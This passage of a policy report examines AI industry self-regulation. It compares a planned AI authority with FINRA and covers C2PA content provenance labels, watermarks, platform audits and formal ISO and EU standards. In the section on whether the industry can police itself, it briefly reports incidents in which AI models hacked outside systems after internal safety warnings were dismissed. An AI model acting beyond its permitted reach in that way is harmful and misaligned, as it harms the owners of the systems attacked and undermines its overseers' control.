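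The SEC in turn supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. This supervision matters because a self-regulator can become too lenient with its members. In 1996, the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers who had coordinated their prices at investors' expense, and the organisation agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better oversight.

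| | FINRA | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law, for more than 3,000 firms | Three founders, and no law that makes others join |
| Rules | A detailed rulebook that the SEC reviews | Planned standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Inspection | Its own examiners, who can demand documents | Probably outside auditors that it certifies |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion and bans on individuals | No announced powers |
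| Effect of expulsion | The firm can't legally trade for the public | The firm can keep selling its models |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None in the current plan |

The authority could copy FINRA's rulebook and inspections without a new law. Members could agree by contract to pay fines, but they could resign before a fine became too large, since no law would require them to belong.

#### Competition law without a supervisor

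The loss of federal oversight also exposes the authority to competition law. In 1959, the New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their wire connections to two Texas brokers, without telling the brokers why or giving them a hearing. The exchange argued that it had a legal duty to regulate its members, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1963, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's action. In 1975, the court upheld the exchange's fixed commissions against a similar challenge because the SEC supervised them.

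An AI authority with a federal supervisor might be able to shut out a careless developer and defend its decision in court. Without that supervisor, three companies that penalised a competitor would look much like the New York Stock Exchange, which lost an antitrust case in 1963. Their lawyers would probably advise them to limit the authority to voluntary standards.

#### Who would join

Meta's reported opposition is a bad sign for how much of the industry the authority will cover. Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon are the other obvious candidates among American companies, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have little reason to submit to a body run by their American rivals. If only the most careful companies join, the authority may add rules mainly for the firms that need them least.

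Developers of open-weight models are harder to regulate. FINRA can stop a broker from making further trades, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the authority would have to act before release. Its planned testing standards could apply to both open and closed models, but some other rules couldn't. For instance, a company can monitor for misuse when it runs the model itself, but not when users download the weights and run them on their own computers.

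Such a rule would amount to a ban on open-weight models above some level of capability. There may be good safety reasons for one, but the founders earn their money mainly from closed models and would be writing a rule against their competitors. Open-weight developers would be right to distrust it unless people from outside the three companies had a real say in writing it. But a looser rule for open models would let a company escape the stricter one by publishing its weights.

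### Whether the industry can police itself

Defenders of self-regulation can fairly point to its speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to dated commitments in about ten weeks, and few laws are made that fast. Companies also understand their own systems better than legislators do, and can revise a test as soon as it stops being useful. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation against the freedom to innovate, including the freedom to find better ways to make models safe. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

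The defenders' best argument is that self-regulation had few alternatives. The administration had turned down a federally supervised body, so in September the practical choice at the federal level was between self-regulation and very little. An auditor with weak powers may still find problems, and its methods could later become law, as the accord allows.

Critics reply that the companies don't bear most of the harm. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions, and that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. This is the case in the ten-firm games where safety isn't worth its cost to the industry even if every firm adopts it. A club can't fix this by itself, because its members would vote for lax rules.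 Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, also doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, and pointed to recent incidents in which AI models had hacked other systems.

One of those incidents supports both sides. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. They might have dismissed warnings from a second internal team too. But the accord also calls for an outside auditor and a board committee, which are meant to hear warnings that executives would rather ignore. Whether they would have acted depends on how independent they are, which the accord leaves to each company.

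The critics' argument about enforcement is stronger. The nuclear institute could turn to a regulator that closed plants, and FINRA can turn to the SEC. Companies also behave better under self-regulation when they expect something worse if it fails. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". That removed much of the federal threat and left California and the European Union, which have transparency laws, as the main governments that could punish a company for breaking a promise.

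## Content provenance labels as a test of the consortium route

Companies did better on their promise to help people recognise AI-generated media than on any other White House commitment they made in 2023. This was partly because C2PA had already designed a label they could use. Labels also resemble game A, so companies that agree on a format through a consortium should want to keep using it.

### One photograph from camera to screen

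#### Capture

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera adds a record called a manifest to the file. The manifest has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the picture, such as when it was taken and the camera model. A claim ties the assertions together, and a digital signature makes later changes to the claim detectable.

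Every manifest needs at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's data. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, so the hash won't match if someone moves the manifest to another picture.

The camera signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the secret one. A certificate links the public key to the signer, as a website's certificate does for the site. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities that may issue these certificates. The camera can also get a timestamp from a trusted service over the internet. If nobody adds a timestamp before the certificate expires, the manifest becomes invalid.

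#### Edit

The photographer crops and brightens the picture, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. An editing program that supports the standard checks the camera's manifest and records the result. It then writes a second manifest that has a new hash, lists the changes and includes the camera's manifest as an "ingredient", and signs it with its own key. A reader can then see which steps the camera's signature covers and which the editing program's covers.

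If the photographer uses a program that doesn't support the standard, the history has a gap. A later program can add a new manifest, but it can't reconstruct what happened in between.

#### Upload

A social media platform usually shrinks and recompresses a picture, which changes the file again. To preserve the history, the platform would have to write its own manifest recording the resizing. Many platforms instead delete the metadata, which saves space and removes private details such as the location of someone's home.

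#### Display

If the record survives, the platform can show a small "Cr" icon that opens the picture's history. Software behind the icon recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on the trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists three results. "Trusted" means that the record is intact and the signer is on the list. "Valid" means that the record is intact but the signer may not be on the list. In the third case, the software finds no record because the picture never had one or someone removed it.

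Even a trusted record doesn't prove that there was a flood, because the camera would also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake one. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) addresses this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional, though only for still pictures. The signing process can also have flaws. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III after a user got the camera to sign an image from another source.

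#### Recovering a lost record

Two techniques can reconnect a picture with a record that a platform has deleted. A watermark is a pattern in the picture, too faint for people to notice. It holds little data, but enough to identify a copy of the manifest in an online store. A fingerprint is a number that software calculates from the picture's appearance and compares with a database. Unlike the hash, it changes little when someone resizes the picture.

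People can remove or fake some watermarks, and a fingerprint gives only a probable match, so C2PA recommends combining them with the signed manifest. This still works only if someone keeps the manifest and a platform looks it up.

### Why each side waits for the others

A label reaches viewers only if several kinds of company support it. In a hypothetical example, cameras and AI generators attach provenance records to 60% of pictures, editing programs preserve 80% of those records, platforms display labels for 10% of the records they receive, and viewers notice 30% of the labels displayed. If the stages are independent, viewers notice a label on about 1.4% of all pictures (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3).

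| Who improves | Pictures on which viewers notice a label |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.4% |
| Cameras and generators, from 60% to 90% | 2.2% |
| Platforms, from 10% to 80% | 11.5% |
| Both | 17.3% |

The same effort by makers of cameras and generators adds less than one percentage point when platforms do little, but almost six when platforms do a lot. Most safety practices lack this network effect. It also gives camera makers little reason to hurry while platforms delete their provenance records, and platforms little reason to build a display while few pictures carry those records.

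Some adopters benefit before the whole chain works. A news agency can check its own photographers' pictures without help from any platform. That gave camera makers a market among professionals.

Platforms have no comparable early benefit. Labels can also annoy the users whose posts a platform depends on. In 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Much of the benefit of labelling goes to the public, who are less likely to be fooled by fakes. So adopting the format resembles game A, but a platform's decision whether to display labels is closer to game B.

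### Where the labels disappear

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) is the cleanest test of whether platforms preserve provenance labels. The newspaper made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, but viewers had to click to see the disclosure, and it didn't mention AI. Because the newspaper checked the file before uploading it, neither the generator nor an editing program could have caused the loss.

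Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in the autumn of 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before. The last column below shows how informative a missing label would be to a viewer, assuming for illustration that half of all pictures are AI-generated and that platforms never label real ones by mistake.

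| Platform | AI content it labelled, March 2026 | Unlabelled pictures that would be AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 25% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 25% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 33% |
| TikTok | About a third | 40% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 46% |

If half of all pictures were AI-generated, a viewer on Instagram would learn almost nothing from a missing label, because close to half of the unlabelled pictures would be AI-generated. Even if 95% of AI-generated pictures were labelled, one unlabelled picture in 21 would be AI-generated. The odds are probably worse for political fakes, because someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no marks.

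AI developers were also partly responsible for missing labels. IPTC, which maintains technical standards for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the March audit that came from OpenAI's models. Meta AI used a different marker, one of IPTC's own metadata tags, which Instagram recognised on some of Meta's images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Indicator found that Meta's AI website didn't seem to attach Content Credentials, even though Meta was on C2PA's steering committee at the time. When the Post tested the consumer version of OpenAI's Sora, the version for software developers added no provenance record.

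Platforms are still the weakest part of the system, because they can undo everyone else's work. The improvement since 2025 suggests that the obstacles are not mainly technical. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have "the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and only need the will to do it. Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, conceded after the first audit that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

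Platforms' own totals are less informative. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. But TikTok used several methods to reach that total, including watermarks and creators' declarations, and the figure doesn't show how many AI-generated items went unlabelled.

### How the coalition grew

#### A merger before a war

C2PA grew out of two projects with different aims. Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, with The New York Times and Twitter, mainly to help creators get credit for their work. Project Origin, which included the BBC and Microsoft, wanted to help audiences check that a news item came from the publisher named on it. In February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA to write one specification for both purposes.

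Neither project had many users yet, so each could give way with little loss, and the industry avoided a fight like the one between Blu-ray and HD DVD. The Content Authenticity Initiative continues as a promotional network, while C2PA, under the non-profit Linux Foundation, maintains the specification.

#### The steering committee

The companies with the most influence over the chain joined later. Sony entered the steering committee in March 2022, Google in February 2024 and OpenAI that May. C2PA announced Meta's entry in September 2024. TikTok joined as an ordinary member in May 2024, when the Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers* called it the first major social platform to support the standard. TikTok moved to the steering committee in July 2026.

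Apple was absent for years, which mattered because people take so many photographs with iPhones. PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) now counts Apple among the companies engaging with the effort. Twitter left after Elon Musk bought it and has suffered no obvious harm from leaving.

Steering members help write the specification but evidently don't have to use it everywhere. Google, Meta and Microsoft were all steering members when the Post found that their platforms removed the record. C2PA could have demanded more of them, but companies that lose nothing by staying out might then have left. It chose a large membership with light duties, which made it much easier to agree on a format than to change what platforms do.

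#### The conformance programme

In June 2025 C2PA began checking products. Before that, any company could say it followed the specification, and verification tools accepted signatures from signers on an informal trust list. Under the new programme, a company signs a legal agreement and submits evidence that its product follows the specification and meets security requirements. C2PA then adds the product to a public list. The programme covers products that create provenance records, products that read them, and the authorities that issue certificates.

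The programme has security levels because a signature proves little if an attacker can steal the key or swap the picture before the camera signs it. The issuing authority examines the product's design and the state of its security, then writes the level into the certificate. A news editor can therefore give more weight to a picture from a camera that stores its key in special hardware than to one from an ordinary app. Google said in September 2025 that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phone had reached level 2, the highest at the time.

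By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA warned buyers that there was a queue. However, C2PA (2026) claims that "thousands of companies and organizations" implement and contribute to the standard, and Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* counts more than 6,000 members in its network, of which 31 companies would be about half of one percent.

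The comparison is a little unfair, because many members are newsrooms or individuals with no product to test, and the programme is young. Products can also follow the specification without passing, though C2PA says the records from such products may not always work with other companies' tools. C2PA froze the old trust list on 1 January 2026, as it had announced, which pushes companies towards the programme because their old certificates will eventually expire.

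The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme with the certification of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. Those brands have an advantage over Content Credentials, because a customer notices at once when headphones won't connect and returns them, while a viewer can't tell when a platform hasn't shown a label. Certifying that a tool reads records correctly doesn't make platforms use it.

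### SynthID and the other watermarks

SynthID is Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-generated images, sound and video. Unlike Content Credentials, it stays in an image when a platform deletes the metadata. But it can't store a list of edits, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reports that heavy compression or filters can hide it (EBU, 2026). The EBU also found that Google's detector missed a Google AI image that had been photographed on a screen.

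Google and OpenAI use both techniques, with the watermark as a backup for the signed record. Google sits on C2PA's steering committee, and its Gemini chatbot checks for both SynthID and Content Credentials. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026, and its detector also looks for C2PA records.

However, companies use competing watermarks. Meta has Content Seal, and TikTok has its own. EBU describes public detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok. Each recognises only content from its own company's tools, even though Google and OpenAI share a watermarking technology. A fact-checker with a suspicious flood picture may have to try all four, and four negative results would still not prove it real. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping.

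#### Whether this is a standards war

C2PA has no serious rival as a standard for signed provenance records, and a single picture can carry both a signed record and a watermark. Unlike a household choosing between VHS and Betamax, a company that adopts SynthID loses nothing by also adopting Content Credentials.

The contest over watermarks is closer to a standards war, but customers won't decide it, because viewers don't buy watermarks. OpenAI's choice of SynthID helps Google, and each additional generator that adopts it would make a Google-run check more useful.

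The outcome matters because signatures and watermarks give control to different parties. Anyone can check a C2PA signature with public information, but a watermark's owner usually controls the detector, partly because forgers with unlimited access could practise until their edits defeated it. If SynthID became the usual watermark, a consortium would govern the signed record, but Google would control the backup and could decide who may add the watermark and who may check for it.

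### Content Credentials at ISO

ISO is considering C2PA's specification as a formal standard, ISO 22144, but it appears to be still a draft. In November 2025, ISO's *Authenticity of Information — Content Credentials* listed it as a Draft International Standard in its enquiry phase, when ISO's members vote and comment. *Authenticity of information*, the entry from the German standards institute DIN, dates the start of the project to October 2024 and lists only a draft from January 2025.

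Some accounts describe the Content Credentials standard as already published, perhaps because they confuse it with JPEG Trust, a separate standard numbered ISO/IEC 21617. ISO's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025) gives January 2025 as the publication date of its first part, a general framework for establishing trust in media. The draft of JPEG Trust had an annex on how it relates to Content Credentials, but different committees are responsible for the two standards.

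The draft of ISO 22144 is on ISO's fast track, so a favourable vote would send it straight to publication. *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, from ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, records a "no" vote with comments. The association thought the technical details were fine but wanted C2PA to update its references to other standards. C2PA has official liaison status with the responsible ISO committee, so it can keep taking part in the work.

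ISO's approval would make the format easier to cite in laws and contracts. It wouldn't restore a single record that a platform had deleted.

### The laws now in force

Governments began to require provenance marks in the summer of 2026. Core transparency duties under both the European Union's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August, according to Duane Morris' *From Disclosure to Detection* (2026).

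#### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to make their content detectable in some way, according to Indicator, and 82 companies signed the marking section of a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Signatories also agreed to offer a detector.

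The EU AI Act leaves the choice of marking technique open, so a company could comply without C2PA. Article 50 covers companies that build or use AI systems, and it doesn't oblige a platform to keep the marks on pictures its users upload.

#### California

California's act covers more of the chain and takes effect in stages. It was due to start in January 2026, but legislators delayed it to August (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

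| Date | Who has to act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI providers with more than a million monthly users | Mark their output and offer a free detection tool |
| 30 September 2026 | Providers of any size whose systems are publicly accessible in California | Much the same, under an amendment known as SB 1000 |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Let users inspect provenance information |
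| 2028 | Makers of cameras and other capture devices | Build provenance information into what the devices record |

*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, gives the last two dates, and Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports the removal of the size threshold. As amended in 2025, the act also forbids large platforms from knowingly removing provenance data where they could feasibly keep it.

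The platform duty addresses the weakest link and favours C2PA without naming it. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1000 defines provenance data by whether its format works with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". Content Credentials are the obvious candidate, and a platform that showed only its own secret watermark might not qualify. The coalition's long membership list therefore helps show that the specification is widely adopted, even though it is weak evidence of what viewers see.

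The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. If a platform's failure to build a display counted as one violation, the penalties for a year would total about $1.8 million, which Meta or Google could easily ignore. The total would be far larger if courts counted every picture as a separate violation. Only public authorities can sue, so the law's effect depends largely on how strictly they read it.

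Other states have followed. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that Washington's version takes effect on 1 February 2027 and that Utah's rules for capture devices apply from 2028. Building one labelling system for everyone is probably simpler for a platform than displaying labels only in those states. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) predicts that the European and Californian rules together will create "a de facto global standard".

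#### Early compliance

The first results don't suggest that a legal deadline is enough. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 providers that exceeded California's million-user threshold. Seven didn't appear to have one. Only one of the six detectors they found correctly identified every image from its own company's tool. The tests took place within weeks of the deadline, so they measure how ready companies were more than how they will eventually behave.

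The effects of the laws and the coalition are hard to separate. TikTok joined the steering committee six days before the rules took effect, and platforms improved their labelling as the deadlines approached. The Content Authenticity Initiative acknowledges that regulation sped up adoption in 2025 but points out that its work began earlier. Legislators would have had no common format to rely on without C2PA, but platforms mostly didn't show labels in the several years they had to do so before the laws.

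### Wide support and reliable use

The table has separate scores for companies' support for Content Credentials and their use of them, because a single set would hide the gap between the two.

| Measure | Support for the format | Reliable use on platforms | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | High among large technology companies | Low to medium | Most have joined C2PA, but platforms labelled only 14% to 67% of AI content in March 2026 |
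| Precision | High | Medium | Software can check a record automatically, but platforms choose when and where to show a label |
| Stringency | Low | Medium | Joining demands little, while keeping records means changing how uploads work |
| Verification | High | High | C2PA lists conforming products, and anyone can post a labelled file and see what happens to it |
| Cost of leaving | Low | Low, but rising | Twitter left without an obvious penalty, while California's platform duty starts in January 2027 |
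| Durability | Medium to high | Low to medium | The format has developed steadily since 2021, but records often vanish on upload |

The format is much more precise than frontier safety frameworks. Two verification programs should agree on whether a record is intact, because a file either matches its hash or doesn't.

Outsiders can also check platforms without permission, just as they can check whether crawlers follow robots.txt. The Post's test used one video and eight accounts. Simple tests like this may explain part of the progress between Indicator's audits, since a platform that deletes labels can expect a journalist to notice. But Instagram performed worst in March and was the only platform that hadn't improved, even though its owner helps run the coalition.

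## Formal standards bodies

C2PA wrote its specification before taking it to ISO. More often, a formal standard starts inside the standards body, where countries vote on whether to begin and experts then draft the text. This usually takes years, but the result has the approval of dozens of countries instead of a few companies.

### How ISO makes a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, with one for each country. Members that want a say in a subject join the committee responsible for it. A proposal must pass through five stages, according to ISO's voting guide.

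| Stage | Who decides | What the text needs to go forward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members, in a three-month vote | A simple majority, and at least five members that will nominate experts |
| Working draft | The experts in a working group | Agreement that they have found the best technical solution |
| Committee draft | Committee members | Consensus on the technical content, after as many drafts as that takes |
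| Enquiry | All national members, in a three-month vote | Two-thirds of committee members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final approval | All national members, in a two-month vote | The same |

The quarter rule gives countries outside the committee some power. Suppose 30 countries sit on a committee and 20 others vote. If 21 committee members approve a draft and nine reject it, the draft meets the two-thirds requirement. But four votes against it from the other 20 countries would still defeat it, because 13 out of 50 is more than a quarter.

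An ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop. The three fixed voting periods add up to eight months, so most of the time goes on drafting and answering objections. ISO reviews each published standard every five years, and then keeps, revises or withdraws it.

Experts in an ISO working group act independently and don't represent their countries, but ISO doesn't pay them. Their employers usually cover their time and travel. Large technology companies can easily afford this, as can consultancies that will later sell advice on the standard, but charities struggle to. National standards bodies fund ISO through subscriptions, and both they and ISO sell copies of the finished standards.

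### How commercial conflict slows a committee

The IETF, which made robots.txt a formal standard, provides the best measurement of how companies affect a committee's speed. It has no national votes. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and a draft advances when the chair judges that the group has reached "rough consensus". The share of participants from private organisations rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

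Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), asked whether this shift slowed the committees down. The study follows 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. For each draft, Simcoe calculated the percentage of organisations on the group's mailing list over the previous year that had commercial internet addresses, ending in .com or .net. Simcoe calls this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

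Working groups with many company representatives might be slow simply because they handle harder technology. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes but doesn't endorse as standards. These documents come from the same groups and go through the same process, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If company representatives delay standards more than they delay these other documents, conflict is the likely cause.

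Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the unendorsed documents. Commercial participation rose 30 points in the 1990s, which corresponds to a delay of about eight months. The average standard took 774 days, and the average unendorsed document took 595.

The estimated effect falls to 5.4 days a point when documents are compared only within the same working group, and rises to 12.3 after correcting for drafts that may have switched from one track to the other. The rise of the suits therefore delayed standards by somewhere between five months and a year. The effect was greatest in technologies close to the user, such as instant messaging, where companies had products to protect.

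Standards with university or non-profit authors also took three to six months longer, though this result is less robust. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade. A company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, but an academic who works on only one has no such concession to offer.

Some of this delay is useful. In Simcoe's model, proposals improve while the committee argues, and the argument goes on too long only if members favour their own technology and can't cheaply compensate the losers.

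The IETF writes compatibility standards, which every participant wants finished eventually. A committee writing AI safety standards would include companies that might be happy if it never finished one. Eight months could therefore be an underestimate for AI, although nobody has measured it.

### Standards for processes and standards for results

A performance standard specifies a required result. In aviation, for example, the limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) converts to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A management-system standard requires an organisation to have a process, such as finding its risks, deciding what to do about them and keeping records, but doesn't specify the result.

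#### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The main formal standard that AI developers hold certificates for is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, published in December 2023. According to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, it requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

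Private firms, not ISO, audit companies and issue the certificates. A certificate shows that an outside auditor examined how a company manages AI and found that it met the standard. A further standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditing firms.

The standard contains no list of dangerous capabilities, no threshold, and no test that a model has to pass before release. Suppose one developer decides that its model may comply with at most one in 10,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, and another decides that one in ten is acceptable. Both could plausibly meet the standard if they record their reasons, put someone in charge of the figure, and act when the model exceeds it.

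Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate from the auditor Schellman in January and called it "independent validation" of its framework for managing risk. Thirteen months later, the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Under a management-system standard, an auditor has little ground to object to such a change if the company follows its own procedure for making it.

CEPA also lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI as holders, but not Meta or SpaceXAI. Some certificates are narrow, such as Microsoft's, which covers two products, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.

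OpenAI probably holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but public sources are inconsistent. StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), a page that tracks companies' certificates, recorded in June 2026 that OpenAI's own portal listed it. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, has no column for the standard, and the list of certificates in the introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* omits it too. The July table is evidently incomplete, since it also leaves out two cloud-security standards that the portal mentions. A customer who cares should ask to see the certificate and check which products it covers.

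#### The evidence from ISO 14001

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know whether certified companies have fewer accidents. The closest evidence comes from studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, under which an organisation sets its own targets and commits to obeying the law. Economists and political scientists have compared certified and uncertified sites for more than twenty years.

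Potoski and Prakash, who linked certification to better compliance with the law, also studied pollution itself. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they compared emissions from more than 3,000 large American sources of air pollution. They controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and tried to correct for the possibility that facilities already improving were more likely to seek certification. Certified facilities still cut their emissions more than the others.

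Philippe Barla found a much smaller effect in a 2007 study of 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec, using monthly data from 1997 to 2003. After certification, plants discharged about 9% less organic waste that uses up oxygen in rivers, but their discharges of suspended solids and waste water didn't fall.

The two studies cover different countries, industries and pollutants, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Both also face the problem that companies choose whether to get certified. A plant manager who gets the budget for cleaner equipment may apply for a certificate in the same year, which makes the equipment's effect look like the certificate's. Statistical corrections can reduce this bias but not eliminate it.

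Certification seems to have a modest benefit, which probably depends on having exact legal limits to build into the system. AI developers have few such limits, so the disappointing results of certification in the chemical industry may be the closer parallel.

### Harmonised standards in Europe

The European Union gives some formal standards a legal effect that ISO can't. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and relies on standards for the technical detail. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the Act borrowed this method from EU product-safety law, and that earlier digital laws such as the data protection regulation didn't use it.

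The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write a standard. Their national members vote on the text. If the Commission approves the text, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard.

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that suspects a breach must disprove conformity. The standard is voluntary, but a company that chooses another way to meet the requirements must itself show that its way is good enough, which most companies prefer to avoid.

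#### The first AI Act standard

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The AI Act standards were due by August 2025, but the two bodies admitted that the standards would slip into 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter. One of them, EN 18286 on quality management, is now in place.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC send the draft to their members for comment |
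| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's reference in the Official Journal gives it legal effect |

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* the two after it.

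EN 18286 is another management-system standard, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that "this standard changes everything". It covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are part of the same planned set.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute for the European standard, EN 18286. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares Article 17 of the Act with existing standards and finds gaps. For example, Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the regulation, but ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent requirement. CEPA expects large companies to adopt both standards and small ones to struggle with the cost.

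#### A law that waited for its standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what many of the requirements meant, so legislators pushed back the dates. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and CEPA reports that some of the most demanding duties now start in 2027 and 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists "the delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons the burden on companies was heavier than legislators had expected.

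If a law can't take effect until a committee finishes its standards, a company that wants to postpone the law has a reason to send members who will prolong the committee's debates. There is no public evidence that anyone did this at JTC 21, and the delay has more innocent explanations. The committee started work three years before the Act was final and had to write standards for a text that kept changing. Simcoe's results also suggest that members can cause a delay without planning one, just by wanting different things.

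The high-risk rules also have little to do with frontier safety, because they apply to AI in particular uses, such as sorting job applications. The Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice currently spells out those duties in place of a standard.

### Frontier frameworks and risk-management standards

No formal standard yet specifies when a frontier model is too dangerous to release. Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, compared the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with formal risk management standards. The main standards were ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI.

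| | Frontier safety frameworks | Risk-management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "risk" | Mostly left implicit | Stated, for example as the probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Dangers covered | A fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | No list, but a procedure for finding dangers, including new ones |
| Point at which to act | Capability thresholds, seldom with reasons for choosing them | Criteria that take account of likelihood and consequences |
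| Tests | Detailed tests of models, with early signs that trigger deeper ones | Several methods, in general terms |
| Safeguards | Specific, such as misuse filters and staged release | General, but the company must justify its choice and assess the risk that remains |

The frameworks' details are better suited to frontier AI, but the frameworks are less rigorous than the standards. Some of these gaps would be easy to fix. A company could add a one-paragraph definition of risk to its framework, and a standards committee could add a section on incident reporting, which several frameworks have and the general standards lack.

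Estimating actual risk from a test result is harder. Suppose tests show that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 1% to 5%. Under a framework, a developer judges whether that crosses a threshold such as "significant" help. A risk-management standard would also call for estimates of how many people might try and what would happen if they succeeded. If 100 people a year attempt the task, and 2% of those who complete it go on to carry out an attack, the model raises the expected rate from one attack every 50 years to one every ten.

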